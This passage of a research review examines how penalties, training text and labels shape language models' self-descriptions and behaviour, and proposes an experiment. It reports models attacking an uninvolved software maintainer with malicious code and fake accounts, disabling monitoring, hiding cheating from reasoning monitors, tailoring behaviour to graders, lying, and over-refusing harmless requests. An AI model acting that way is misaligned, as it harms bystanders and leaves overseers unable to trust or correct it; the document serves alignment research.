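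The activation directions for harmful answers and bad self-ratings had a cosine similarity close to zero in every model. A simple classifier could detect harmful answers from the activations, and another could detect bad self-ratings even more accurately, but neither worked reliably on the other task. If a single internal label of "bad system" produced both the harmful answers and the bad self-ratings, the two directions should have been more similar.

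The researchers call this analysis preliminary, with good reason. The harm direction comes from prose answers to provocative questions and the self-description direction from ratings and forced choices, so each may partly reflect the format of its task. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a flawed comparison would also tend to give a result near zero. The directions were also just as separate in the models whose self-descriptions matched their conduct, so the separation makes a mismatch possible but can't explain why it appeared in only three of the six models.

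The researchers in this study did not test whether changing one direction affected the other. One such test would be to subtract the self-description direction while a model answers ordinary questions. If the answers became less harmful, that would be evidence that a self-label affects conduct. If only the model's self-ratings improved, the self-description would look more like a by-product.

### Training a model on another model's account of itself

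To learn whether a model's self-descriptions affect its conduct, researchers have to change the descriptions and then measure the conduct. Tagade and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned through training on unpopular tastes in art and music. They asked it about its own nature, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on its answers alone. The copy became slightly more misaligned overall than the first model. It was more willing to disable monitoring or frame a colleague, although its answers to open questions were less misaligned.

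As a control, the researchers trained another copy on self-descriptions written by the original GPT-4.1, and it did not become misaligned to any similar degree. This shows that training on the misaligned model's self-descriptions in particular, rather than on self-descriptions in general, caused the first copy's misalignment.

The experiment doesn't show that the copy went wrong because it had learned a bad opinion of itself. Tagade and colleagues point to another explanation, subliminal learning, in which one model passes on traits to another through text that doesn't appear to mention them. If that happened here, training the copy on the misaligned model's recipes or travel tips might have had the same effect as training it on the self-descriptions. Testing this would help to separate the two explanations. The researchers also tested only one model and one harmful dataset.

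Good self-descriptions can also have an effect. Tagade and colleagues mixed the original GPT-4.1's self-descriptions into the data on unpopular tastes, and these protected the model better than ordinary harmless conversations did. This is fairly good evidence that the subject of the added text matters, although the two kinds of text may have differed in other ways. Combining the self-descriptions with inoculation prompting gave stronger protection than either method alone, though the model still learned some of the unpopular tastes.

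In one experiment, Weckauff and colleagues trained Qwen on 600 examples of an AI assistant claiming to be conscious before training it on harmful advice. Compared with training on the harmful advice alone, this made the model rate itself as more misaligned but left the share of harmful answers almost unchanged. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a worse self-description always leads to worse conduct. It is still compatible with the weaker idea that only some self-descriptions affect conduct, and the added examples contained claims to be conscious, not admissions of guilt.

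Training a model to describe itself better can also change its behaviour, leaving the description out of date. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports on models trained to predict their own tendency to agree. All of them became much better at it, but the training also changed how they behaved, so a prediction that matched the old behaviour was no longer quite right about the new model. The paper recommends measuring the behaviour again after training and comparing the prediction with the new measurement.

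### A reputation in the training text

News reports and fiction give AI systems a reputation before any particular model exists. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of this reputation by training four language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same kind of text with most writing about AI filtered out. For the other two, the researchers added invented documents, about 1% of the data, that described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

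The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction. In each, an AI system faced a dilemma, chose one of two actions, and had reasons for rejecting the other. The researchers then gave the models similar dilemmas. The documents covered 2,671 of these, each more than 2,700 times on average. Another 1,503 had no matching documents, so the researchers could see whether the lesson carried over to new cases. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

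| Text about AI in the training data | Dilemmas covered by the documents | Dilemmas not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The models were designed to differ only in their training text, so this is evidence that the text caused the differences in their behaviour. The results give little support to the fear that a bad reputation alone will make a model behave badly. Each dilemma had two options, so a model choosing at random would pick the bad one half the time. The third model was trained on thousands of stories in which an AI chose the bad option in almost the same situation, but its rate of bad choices was still close to half, and the stories had no effect on new dilemmas. Labelling theorists paid much more attention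 to accusations than to praise, but in this experiment the documents that described AI favourably had a far larger effect, which carried over to new dilemmas.

Removing most writing about AI also helped, which suggests that what people ordinarily write about AI does some harm. But the filter removed neutral and favourable writing as well as criticism, along with stories about hostile non-human minds, so the improvement can't be attributed to the loss of accusations alone.

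The effect of the good documents survived later training. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues think early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But bad documents added only towards the end of pre-training left a lasting increase in misaligned choices, so the timing seems to matter. For the chatbot whose predecessor helped a stalker, newspaper reports might do more damage if they came late in pre-training than if they were spread throughout it.

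These findings are more encouraging than OpenAI's, in which documents about well-behaved AI made no substantial difference in more realistic tests. The two studies used different models and later training. Tice and colleagues used small models and did not include the reinforcement learning that companies now use to improve reasoning. The good documents did not protect against emergent misalignment.

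A limitation that matters more for labelling theory is that the models answered multiple-choice questions about what they would do, without having to do it. Their answers are closer to self-description than to conduct. The documents may have taught the models what a good AI system says it would choose, and finding out whether they would act accordingly requires a different kind of test.

### Grok and its surname

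In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler" and repeating antisemitic tropes (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Musk blamed a faulty change to the system prompt and said Grok had been too eager to please its users (PC Gamer, *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*). The name became a meme, and soon afterwards it reappeared when people asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname.

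xAI said on 15 July that Grok 4 has no surname, so when someone asked for one, it searched the internet, and its searches "picked up a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler'" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A similar problem arose when users asked what it thought about a topic, because it looked up what Musk or xAI had said and tried to match their views.

The story resembles Tannenbaum's account of the boy who comes to share his neighbours' opinion of him. A system misbehaves, the public talks about it, and the system repeats what the public said. But xAI's explanation involves searching, not training. The search results became part of the text Grok was processing in that conversation and did not change its weights, so the label would be absent from a new conversation without the search. Had xAI trained a later model on the same web pages, the meme could have changed that model's weights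 and affected even conversations without a search.

In this case, a public label influenced what Grok called itself. This is not evidence that the label made Grok behave worse in other ways, because the antisemitic posts came before the meme. We also cannot determine from xAI's account how much Grok would have absorbed from the same pages in training.

xAI fixed the problem by changing the system prompt. The new version told Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity and to "represent the identity you already know". According to Willison, the company later added that this applied "even when asked". As a remedy for a malicious nickname, this is sensible. It would be much less helpful for a system like Weckauff and colleagues' inverted models, whose existing account of themselves was too favourable, because it would lead the system to ignore true reports of its misconduct along with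 the false ones.

### Condemning an attack and carrying it out

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared what Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 said about an act with what it did. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing Mythos 5's hacking abilities when the model attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation that could not harm anyone.

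During long tasks like this one, software condenses the record of a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person or that the model was on the real internet. With each edited summary, they let the model continue the task in some runs and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test in others.

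With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Because they controlled what each summary contained, this is causal evidence that the added information changed the model's answers about the attack but not whether it attacked, and that the explicit prohibition prevented most attacks.

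Six of the seven models tested, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all made by Anthropic. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The researchers think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test. If so, its restraint might not carry over to ordinary work.

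Some of Mythos 5's reasoning resembled the excuses that Sykes and Matza described. It often decided that its victim was simulated, for instance because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such files, so this wasn't evidence that the maintainer was a machine. But excuses can't explain all of the attacks, because in many of them the model stated no objection that an excuse would have to overcome. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacks involved any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

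These questions were about an act and its victim, so the study doesn't directly test a self-label. It does show that a model can give the right moral answer in one setting and not act on it in another. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they did not test this. If they are right, asking a model what kind of system it is would mostly show how well its training had prepared it to answer questions.

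### How much a good answer is worth

A favourable self-description should therefore reassure developers only a little. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a new model is broadly harmful. Suppose also that every sound model describes itself as aligned, and that half of all harmful models do too, as with three of Weckauff and colleagues' six versions of Qwen. By Bayes' rule,

chance of harm after a good answer = (0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.05

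The good answer lowers the estimated risk from 10% to about 5%. A bad answer would be far more informative, because on these assumptions only a harmful model gives one. The 50% is illustrative, since six datasets are not a representative sample of the ways training can go wrong.

A model's claim to be aligned is even weaker evidence if developers have trained it to describe itself favourably. If 95% of harmful models now call themselves aligned, the risk that a model making this claim is harmful is about 9.5%, almost the same as before it answered. This is a problem for any company that shapes a model's self-description and also wants to use it as a warning. Confessions of the kind that Joglekar and colleagues trained are somewhat different because a scorer can compare each one with a particular answer, which gives the scorer much more to check than a general claim to be trustworthy.

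Weckauff and colleagues conclude that testing a model's conduct is more reliable than asking the model about it, and that one answer per question is not enough. All six of their harmful models looked safer when judged on one answer per question than on the worst of ten. Testing the email chatbot this way means sending it many requests from people who sound jealous, some in the middle of longer tasks, and counting how often it helps them get into someone else's account.

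## What penalising an output changes beyond that output

Counting how often the chatbot helps jealous users would show whether a penalty had worked, but not what else it had changed. Most of the evidence on broad changes comes from training that makes bad answers more likely, and we can't assume that penalties have the opposite side effects. The answer that replaces a penalised one depends largely on what the model was already likely to write.

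### Where the probability goes

Suppose the chatbot has five possible answers to the request about the former partner's email account. It can give the steps, refuse, change the subject, claim not to know how email passwords work, or decline and help with something legitimate, such as securing the user's own accounts after a break-up. The model gives each answer a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If the chatbot gives the steps and scores below the baseline, the update changes the logits as follows:

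logit of the penalised answer: falls by s × (1 − its probability)

logit of every other answer: rises by s × its own probability

Here s combines the training step size with the distance between the score and the baseline. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the same pattern, up to a common factor, for the individual tokens of an answer.

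Penalising an output raises the probability of the alternatives that were already likely the most. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves that a single such update never spreads probability more evenly among the alternatives, and that if they all start equally likely, they stay that way. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a few options hold nearly all the probability, most of what a penalty removes from one goes to the others.

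Developers can also train the model to imitate a written refusal. This reverses the signs in the arithmetic, so the refusal's logit rises and all the others fall. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains that imitation doesn't penalise any specific wrong token. The others lose probability only because the total must stay at one.

Preference training uses a pair of answers to the same request, one marked as better. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In this simplified model, it raises the better answer's logit, lowers the worse one's and leaves the other logits unchanged. The table shows the result of applying each method once to the same invented starting point, with s = 3, a far larger step than developers would take.

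| Answer | Before training | Penalty on the steps | Imitating a refusal | Imitating safe help | Pair: safe help preferred to the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in steps | 40% | 5% | 4% | 9% | 1% |
| Refusal | 30% | 60% | 88% | 10% | 19% |
| Change of subject | 15% | 19% | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Lie about not knowing | 10% | 11% | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| Safe help | 5% | 5% | 2% | 68% | 64% |

The penalty and the written refusal suppress the steps about equally well. But the penalty leaves the lie slightly more likely than before, and the written refusal suppresses every other answer, including safe help. Only the two methods that show the model an example of safe help make such help common. In a real model, answers share weights, so training on one can change the others in ways this table leaves out.

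When the model replaces a penalised output with another response, it gets practice at that kind of response. Refusing is practice at turning people away, changing the subject is practice at dodging questions, and lying is practice at deceiving users. Helping safely is practice at considering both the user and the former partner. Under the persona selection model, the penalty slightly improves the inferred character, but the replacement is also evidence about that character.

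The scoring method can make this worse. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to each request and uses their average score as the baseline. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, four of which contain the steps, and a scorer that checks only for the steps gives those four 0 and the others 1. The average is 0.75, so the answers with the steps are 0.75 below the baseline and the others are 0.25 above it. Penalising the steps therefore also rewards every answer that leaves them out, including any that contain lies.

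*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) compares how such methods change the proportions of several correct answers in an idealised model. GRPO preserves the proportions, apart from random drift, and DPO makes them more equal. Repeatedly imitating the model's own correct answers makes the most common one displace the others. So two developers using different methods may suppress the same bad answer equally well and still end up with models that have different habits in its place.

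### Training with penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues separated the effect of penalties from that of rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems using only its wrong answers. Its first-try accuracy on a standard test rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.3% that GRPO achieved using both right and wrong answers. It still solved 96.9% of the problems when given 256 tries at each, the same as before training. Training on right answers alone cut that figure to 91.2%, because the model settled on a narrower range of solutions. Penalties also stop changing the model once it no longer makes the mistake.

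These results suggest that a penalty can be fairly gentle. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it refines what a model already knows without teaching much that is new. But their experiments used maths problems, where the right answer is often among the model's likely alternatives to a wrong one. A chatbot's likely alternatives to giving break-in steps may include a lie, and the experiments did not measure honesty or character.

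Penalising a bad answer also penalises its harmless parts. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) points out that these include phrases such as "The answer is", which had nothing to do with the mistake. The damage to such phrases should be small, since Zhu and colleagues' analysis indicates that the update shrinks when the model is nearly certain of a token.

Less predictable words are more of a worry. According to *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), penalising a wrong maths answer can make correct ones less likely if the model represents them similarly. Many of the penalised words responsible for this were correct in themselves, such as "odd" and "prime". Instructions for recovering one's own account share a lot of vocabulary with instructions for breaking into someone else's, so penalising the break-in instructions might well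 make the recovery instructions less likely too.

### Traits that rise with the score

An answer has many traits besides the one that the scorer checks. It may be long, flattering or dishonest. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how such traits spread with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Its central term is the covariance between the trait and success, here the score:

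change in the trait ∝ average of (score × trait) − (average score × average trait)

Suppose the trait is lying, with a value of 1 for the lie and 0 for the other answers, and the starting probabilities are those in the table. If everything except the break-in steps scores 1, the average score is 0.6 and the covariance is 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.04. Because the covariance is positive, lying becomes more common, although nobody meant to reward it. If the lie also scores 0, the average score falls to 0.5 and the covariance is 0 − 0.5 × 0.10 = −0.05, so lying becomes less common.

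Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO. The equation implies that selection can't favour a trait that none of the answers shows, or that all of them show equally. If the chatbot's answers about the email account don't differ in how it regards itself, scoring them can't select for a better or worse self-image. Training could still change its self-image indirectly, through the shared weights.

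### Penalties on refusing

The closest thing to a direct test of whether a narrow penalty spreads comes from an experiment that penalised good behaviour. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, wanted models to stop refusing requests in one field. They collected a model's own refusals in that field and trained the model to make them less likely, without showing it what to write instead. Their method is DPO with the better answer removed. If ρ is the refusal's current probability divided by its original probability, the strength of the penalty is

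2ρ^β ÷ (1 + ρ^β)

where β is a positive constant. The strength starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the refusal becomes rare.

The table gives refusal scores for two small open models before and after this training. All the penalised refusals were responses to requests that a judge model had placed in the "safety" category, one of seven.

| Kind of request | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
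|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (penalised) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 18.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 13.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| Harmless requests | 42.0 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 10.5 |

A penalty alone can therefore change behaviour in fields the training didn't cover. In Mistral, its effects spread about as far as those of imitation. When Mushtaq and colleagues instead fine-tuned Mistral on answers that complied with the safety requests, its bias score fell to 45.0 and its cybersecurity score to 17.0.

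How far the change spread depended on the field. Penalising Mistral's refusals about cybersecurity cut its safety score from 94 to 64 but hardly affected its scores in most other fields. In an early layer of the original Mistral, the direction for cybersecurity specifically resembled the activations for safety requests, while the direction for safety overlapped with all the other fields. This fits the explanation that training spreads to requests the model represents similarly.

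Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread emergent misalignment, but they measured only whether the models refused. Betley and colleagues' jailbroken models also refused less, but they seldom volunteered anything malicious. Mushtaq and colleagues' models may likewise have lost a general habit of refusing without changing in character. They were also penalised for refusing, and refusals in different fields may share more mechanisms than harmful answers do. The effects of penalising break-in steps might spread less, or differently.

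One failed attempt also shows why it matters what replaces a penalised output. When the researchers first penalised Qwen's safety refusals by training a small set of added weights, the model kept refusing, but wrote its refusals as computer code instead of in the usual wording. The researchers had to retrain the whole model to get the effect they wanted.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports on reinforcement learning that also rewarded models for not refusing. After this training, every model tested took harmful actions more often when working as an agent. One open model, gpt-oss-20b, also lied more, though the rate of lying barely changed in models that had been through character training. Flagrant emergent misalignment stayed close to zero in all of them. So a narrow change in what training rewards can make a model behave somewhat worse in other settings without producing anything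 like the insecure-code model's talk of enslaving humanity.

### Refusing too much

If refusals in different fields fall together, they may also rise together, so penalising help with break-ins could make the chatbot refuse people who only want to recover their own accounts. The bottom row of the table gives some support for this. Qwen's score for refusing harmless requests fell from 51.5 to 10.5 along with its proper refusals, although Mistral's fell much less. Mushtaq and colleagues did not test whether refusals also rise together.

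They found in another experiment that the two kinds of refusal can be separated. They trained Mistral to comply with safety requests while also showing it refusals from the other fields and ordinary answers to harmless requests. Its cybersecurity score rose to 99.0 and its bias score stayed at 96.0, but its score for refusing harmless requests fell from 42.0 to 11.5. Adding examples worked less well alongside the penalty, which still left the bias score at 56.5, far below the original.

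Another remedy is to score harmful and harmless requests differently. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a second scorer that judges answers to harmless requests by whether they refuse. If a developer of the email chatbot used only the first scorer, a refusal would get full marks whoever owned the account, and the training data would give the chatbot no reason to help the owner.

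### Hiding the fault

Training penalises only the faults that the scorer detects. If the scorer detects nine in ten plain versions of some misconduct but only two in ten disguised ones, the disguised version gets a higher average score. Training will favour it over the plain version, although the developers wanted neither.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found this happening in 2025 when they penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat on coding tasks. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model often went on cheating but stopped stating its intention, which made it harder to catch. This differs from secondary deviance because the model need not have any view of itself to end up this way. It lost points for stating its intention but not for cheating that went undetected.

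*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* addresses the opposite mismatch, where the final answer is safe but the reasoning behind it is not. Its method scores the reasoning as well as the answer. The score is higher the earlier the model recognises in its reasoning that a request is harmful, and zero if it never does. This should help prevent answers that are safe only on the surface, but OpenAI's result suggests that a model might learn to write the recognition that earns a high score, whether or not that recognition affects what the model does.

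### A lesson about the grader

A model that hides a fault from a scorer may have learned only a habit that happened to score well, or it may have learned more generally to work out what the scorer wants and supply it. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, and OpenAI investigated the second possibility together. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

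Seeking reward is different from reward hacking, though the two are easily confused. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a reward-seeking model that could cheat on a coding test but writes a proper solution because it reasons that a grader would probably notice the cheating. This model resembles the offender in deterrence theory, who behaves well because the police are nearby, whereas Braithwaite hoped for people who would not think of committing the offence.

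Good behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two when the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on different invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models came from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

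| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| From early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| From late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. Before it read any documents, the late copy broke the promise about 87% of the time, so it became honest only after learning that honesty would score well. In tests on coding style, such as whether to use double quotes, the later copies also sided with the grader more. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

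A reward-seeking model might learn from a penalty on the email steps only that graders mark such answers down, and nothing about what sort of system gives them. Højmark and colleagues argue that training against misconduct may change only such a model's beliefs about what earns a good score in particular settings. Its conduct would improve where it expected a grader, and perhaps nowhere else. They cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

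The o3 experiment does not show that safety penalties have this effect, because the run contained none. The result also may not hold for other models. In a one-person course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. However, Højmark and colleagues found that training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

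One explanation for these differences is the variety of the training tasks. Guessing what the grader wants can earn reward on every kind of task, while a habit that suits only one kind earns none on the others. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very unlikely at the start, provided the tasks are diverse enough. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help researchers compare and test arguments about why traits spread, most of which have so far been qualitative.

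If variety does favour reward-seeking, developers face a trade-off. Varied training is the usual way to make a lesson carry over to new situations, including the lesson not to help stalkers, but it may also make the model more likely to learn to please graders instead. Puria (2026) argues in *Puria's Shortform* that rewards strengthen whatever motive produced the rewarded behaviour, as well as the behaviour itself. A model that refused out of concern for the former partner would get the same score as one that refused in order to please the scorer, and training would reinforce whichever motive was at work.

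Describing the evaluator to a model during training can change what the model learns. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check users' sums and often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong ones. Each training request stated how easily the evaluator was swayed. When the researchers later described a strict evaluator, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs hardly improved, and the task was very simple, but the result shows that a model can learn to behave differently for different kinds of evaluator. This would be useful if developers controlled the description, but dangerous if the model had to guess what kind of evaluator it faced.

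### Repairing one fault at a time

Developers may still be able to correct a single fault without causing unwanted changes elsewhere. Chen and colleagues' automated research agents reduced ten faults in small models, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, depending on the fault. The rules excluded any method that damaged the model's general abilities, partly because safety training can make a model refuse too much. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced human researchers, who could not test and revise their proposals.

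The methods that worked often did not use penalties. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own answers that did not flatter the user. To get cleaner examples, the agents adjusted the model's activations while it wrote, pushing it away from flattery. This is like imitating safe help in the chatbot example, with the model itself supplying the replacement. These results show that narrow repairs can succeed, but they are weak evidence about what penalties do.

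OpenAI has tried a broader approach that uses scores instead of examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to strengthen traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. According to Samyani and Jozdien's *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), this improved results on several alignment tests beyond the trained scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main findings with GRPO on an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, which also became better at resisting prompts designed to give it a bad persona. Their results on two newer models were much weaker, perhaps because their training data was not good enough or those models had less room to improve.

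GRPO rewards some answers and penalises others, so these experiments can't show how much the penalties contributed. They are still evidence against a pessimistic reading of labelling theory, which holds that systematically penalising bad answers must give the model a worse character.

It is less certain whether such repairs last, because Anthropic did not test whether the automated researchers' improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. One reason to expect some of them to last is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model produces. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) calls this a safety buffer. In one environment that rewarded harmful exploitation, larger chat models learned little of it, while two models of similar size without safety training learned a lot.

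When Wang and colleagues rewarded wrong answers, they similarly found that models trained only to be helpful became substantially more misaligned than models that had also been through safety training. A past penalty may protect the model simply by making harmful answers too rare to come up in later training. But in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, the effect of safety training depended on the environment, and safety training could also increase misalignment.

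### Self-description before and after penalties

No study seems to have penalised a model's harmful answers and compared what the model said about itself before and after, though this is the measurement that matters most to labelling theory. Vaugrante and colleagues tracked models' self-ratings through harmful training and repair, but they repaired the models by training them to imitate good answers rather than by penalising harmful ones.

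The closest study is Zhong (2026), *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, which its author calls a toy project. Zhong trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself, and let it choose its own scores from 0 to 9. Before training, the model always said that it was Qwen, made by Alibaba, and denied having feelings. After training, some versions took on other identities, including "the Guardian Angel of China", and many claimed to be conscious or to have feelings. Some of these claims came from versions that answered "yes" to almost any question.

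The project shows that scores alone can drastically change a model's self-description, with no written label for the model to copy. But these scores were not penalties for harm, and training on questions about the model could be expected to change its answers to such questions. Zhong repeated the training 60 times from the same model, with the same prompts in the same order, and the resulting models all differed somewhat. Comparing a model before and after a single training run with a safety penalty would therefore be very weak evidence of what the penalty had done to its self-description.

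## An experiment that would test the distinction

The largest weakness in the evidence on penalties and self-description is that no published study seems to have varied the penalty and the label separately. Researchers who penalised outputs gave their models no label in words, and the studies of self-description were not designed to measure penalties. Repeated training runs would fix a smaller weakness, but not this one. The experiment proposed here would vary both the penalty and the label. Nobody has run it, and its numbers of requests and runs are only suggestions.

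### The training signal and the note

The experiment needs an open model that has learned to be helpful but not to refuse, because there would be almost nothing to penalise if the model almost never explained how to break into an account. The researchers ask it 3,000 questions about getting into other people's accounts and keep its harmful answers. They then use those same answers to train fresh copies of the model. Some copies learn to imitate the harmful answers, some receive a penalty for them, and others receive the penalty and also learn to imitate a good reply, such as advice on securing the user's own accounts. All copies also train on 3,000 ordinary requests with ordinary answers.

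The copies that imitate harmful answers show whether the model is capable of the broad change. If they don't become misaligned, a lack of change after penalties will mean very little. The good replies are worth including because of a result in Epifano's *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026). Epifano either deleted a quarter of the bad answers from training data containing bad medical advice or replaced them with corrected ones. Correction reduced emergent misalignment more than deletion did, while rewording the answers but keeping the bad advice had no clear benefit. Epifano used only imitation, so the effect of adding corrections to a penalty is still unknown.

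The other factor is a short reviewer's note after each harmful answer. These examples are all 23 words long.

| Type of note | Example |
|---|---|
| Criticism of the act | This answer gave someone a way into an account that belongs to another person. That was wrong, because it exposes her private messages. |
| Criticism of character | This assistant is the kind of system that helps people intrude on others. It is untrustworthy and does not care about anyone's privacy. |
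| Criticism of the act, affirmation of character | This assistant is trustworthy and cares about people's privacy. This answer was wrong, because it gave someone a way into another person's account. |
| Neutral (control) | This answer concerns an email account. The exchange took place on a weekday, and a reviewer later filed it with other similar ones. |

Some copies of the model get no note, but they train on less text than the rest, so the copies with the neutral note are a fairer comparison. Length matters. Rao and colleagues found that an apparently rapid cure for misalignment mostly disappeared once good and bad answers were equally long.

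A further control reverses the labels. The criticism of character follows harmless answers, such as help for someone who has lost their own password, and a note of simple approval follows the break-in steps. These cases correspond to Becker's falsely accused person and his undetected offender. Pairing each of the three training signals with each of the four note conditions and two controls gives 18 combinations.

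### Why the note must be in the training text

A score carries no words, so if a developer wrote "bad answer" beside it in one case and "bad system" in another, the two resulting models would be identical. The criticism has to be part of the training text. The quantity that training reduces is therefore

L = A(x, y) − log p_θ(note | x, y)

where x is the request, y is the harmful answer and A is the term that rewards or penalises the answer. The second term trains the model to predict the note. Without it, a note placed after the answer would have no effect on the weights, because a language model processes text from left to right and the answer's probability doesn't depend on what follows. This is also an advantage. At the start of training, the push on the answer is the same whichever note comes after it, so later differences must come from the notes.

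The note comes after the answer because a note placed before it would work like an inoculation prompt and might later become a trigger. This order is also closer to Becker's account, in which the label follows the act.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on third-person stories about people can give the assistant those people's traits. A model trained on thousands of scathing notes might therefore pick up the reviewer's harshness, regardless of what the notes condemn, so all the notes should have the same calm tone and come from the same fictional reviewer.

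Training on critical notes may also fail to teach a model that the answer was unacceptable. According to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, models trained on documents that repeatedly denied a claim often treated it as true. Specific corrections reduced the average belief rate only to 39.9% across six claims, and the effect also occurred with documents meant as warnings. The notes should therefore not repeat the break-in steps, and the researchers should check what each model learned from the notes by asking it whether the answer was acceptable.

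### Five things to measure

The researchers should first measure the penalised behaviour on new requests for help with break-ins. Comparing cells after a fixed number of training steps could mislead, because one kind of note might only slow the learning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master a narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. Lowering GPT-4o's learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment while preserving 97.7% of its performance on the task. The researchers should save copies of the model throughout training and compare cells at points where the models help with break-ins at the same rate.

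For harm in distant domains, the usual handful of questions is too small. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, offer a larger test called EMERGE, which has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. It drops items on the subject of the training data and compares each model with its earlier self:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

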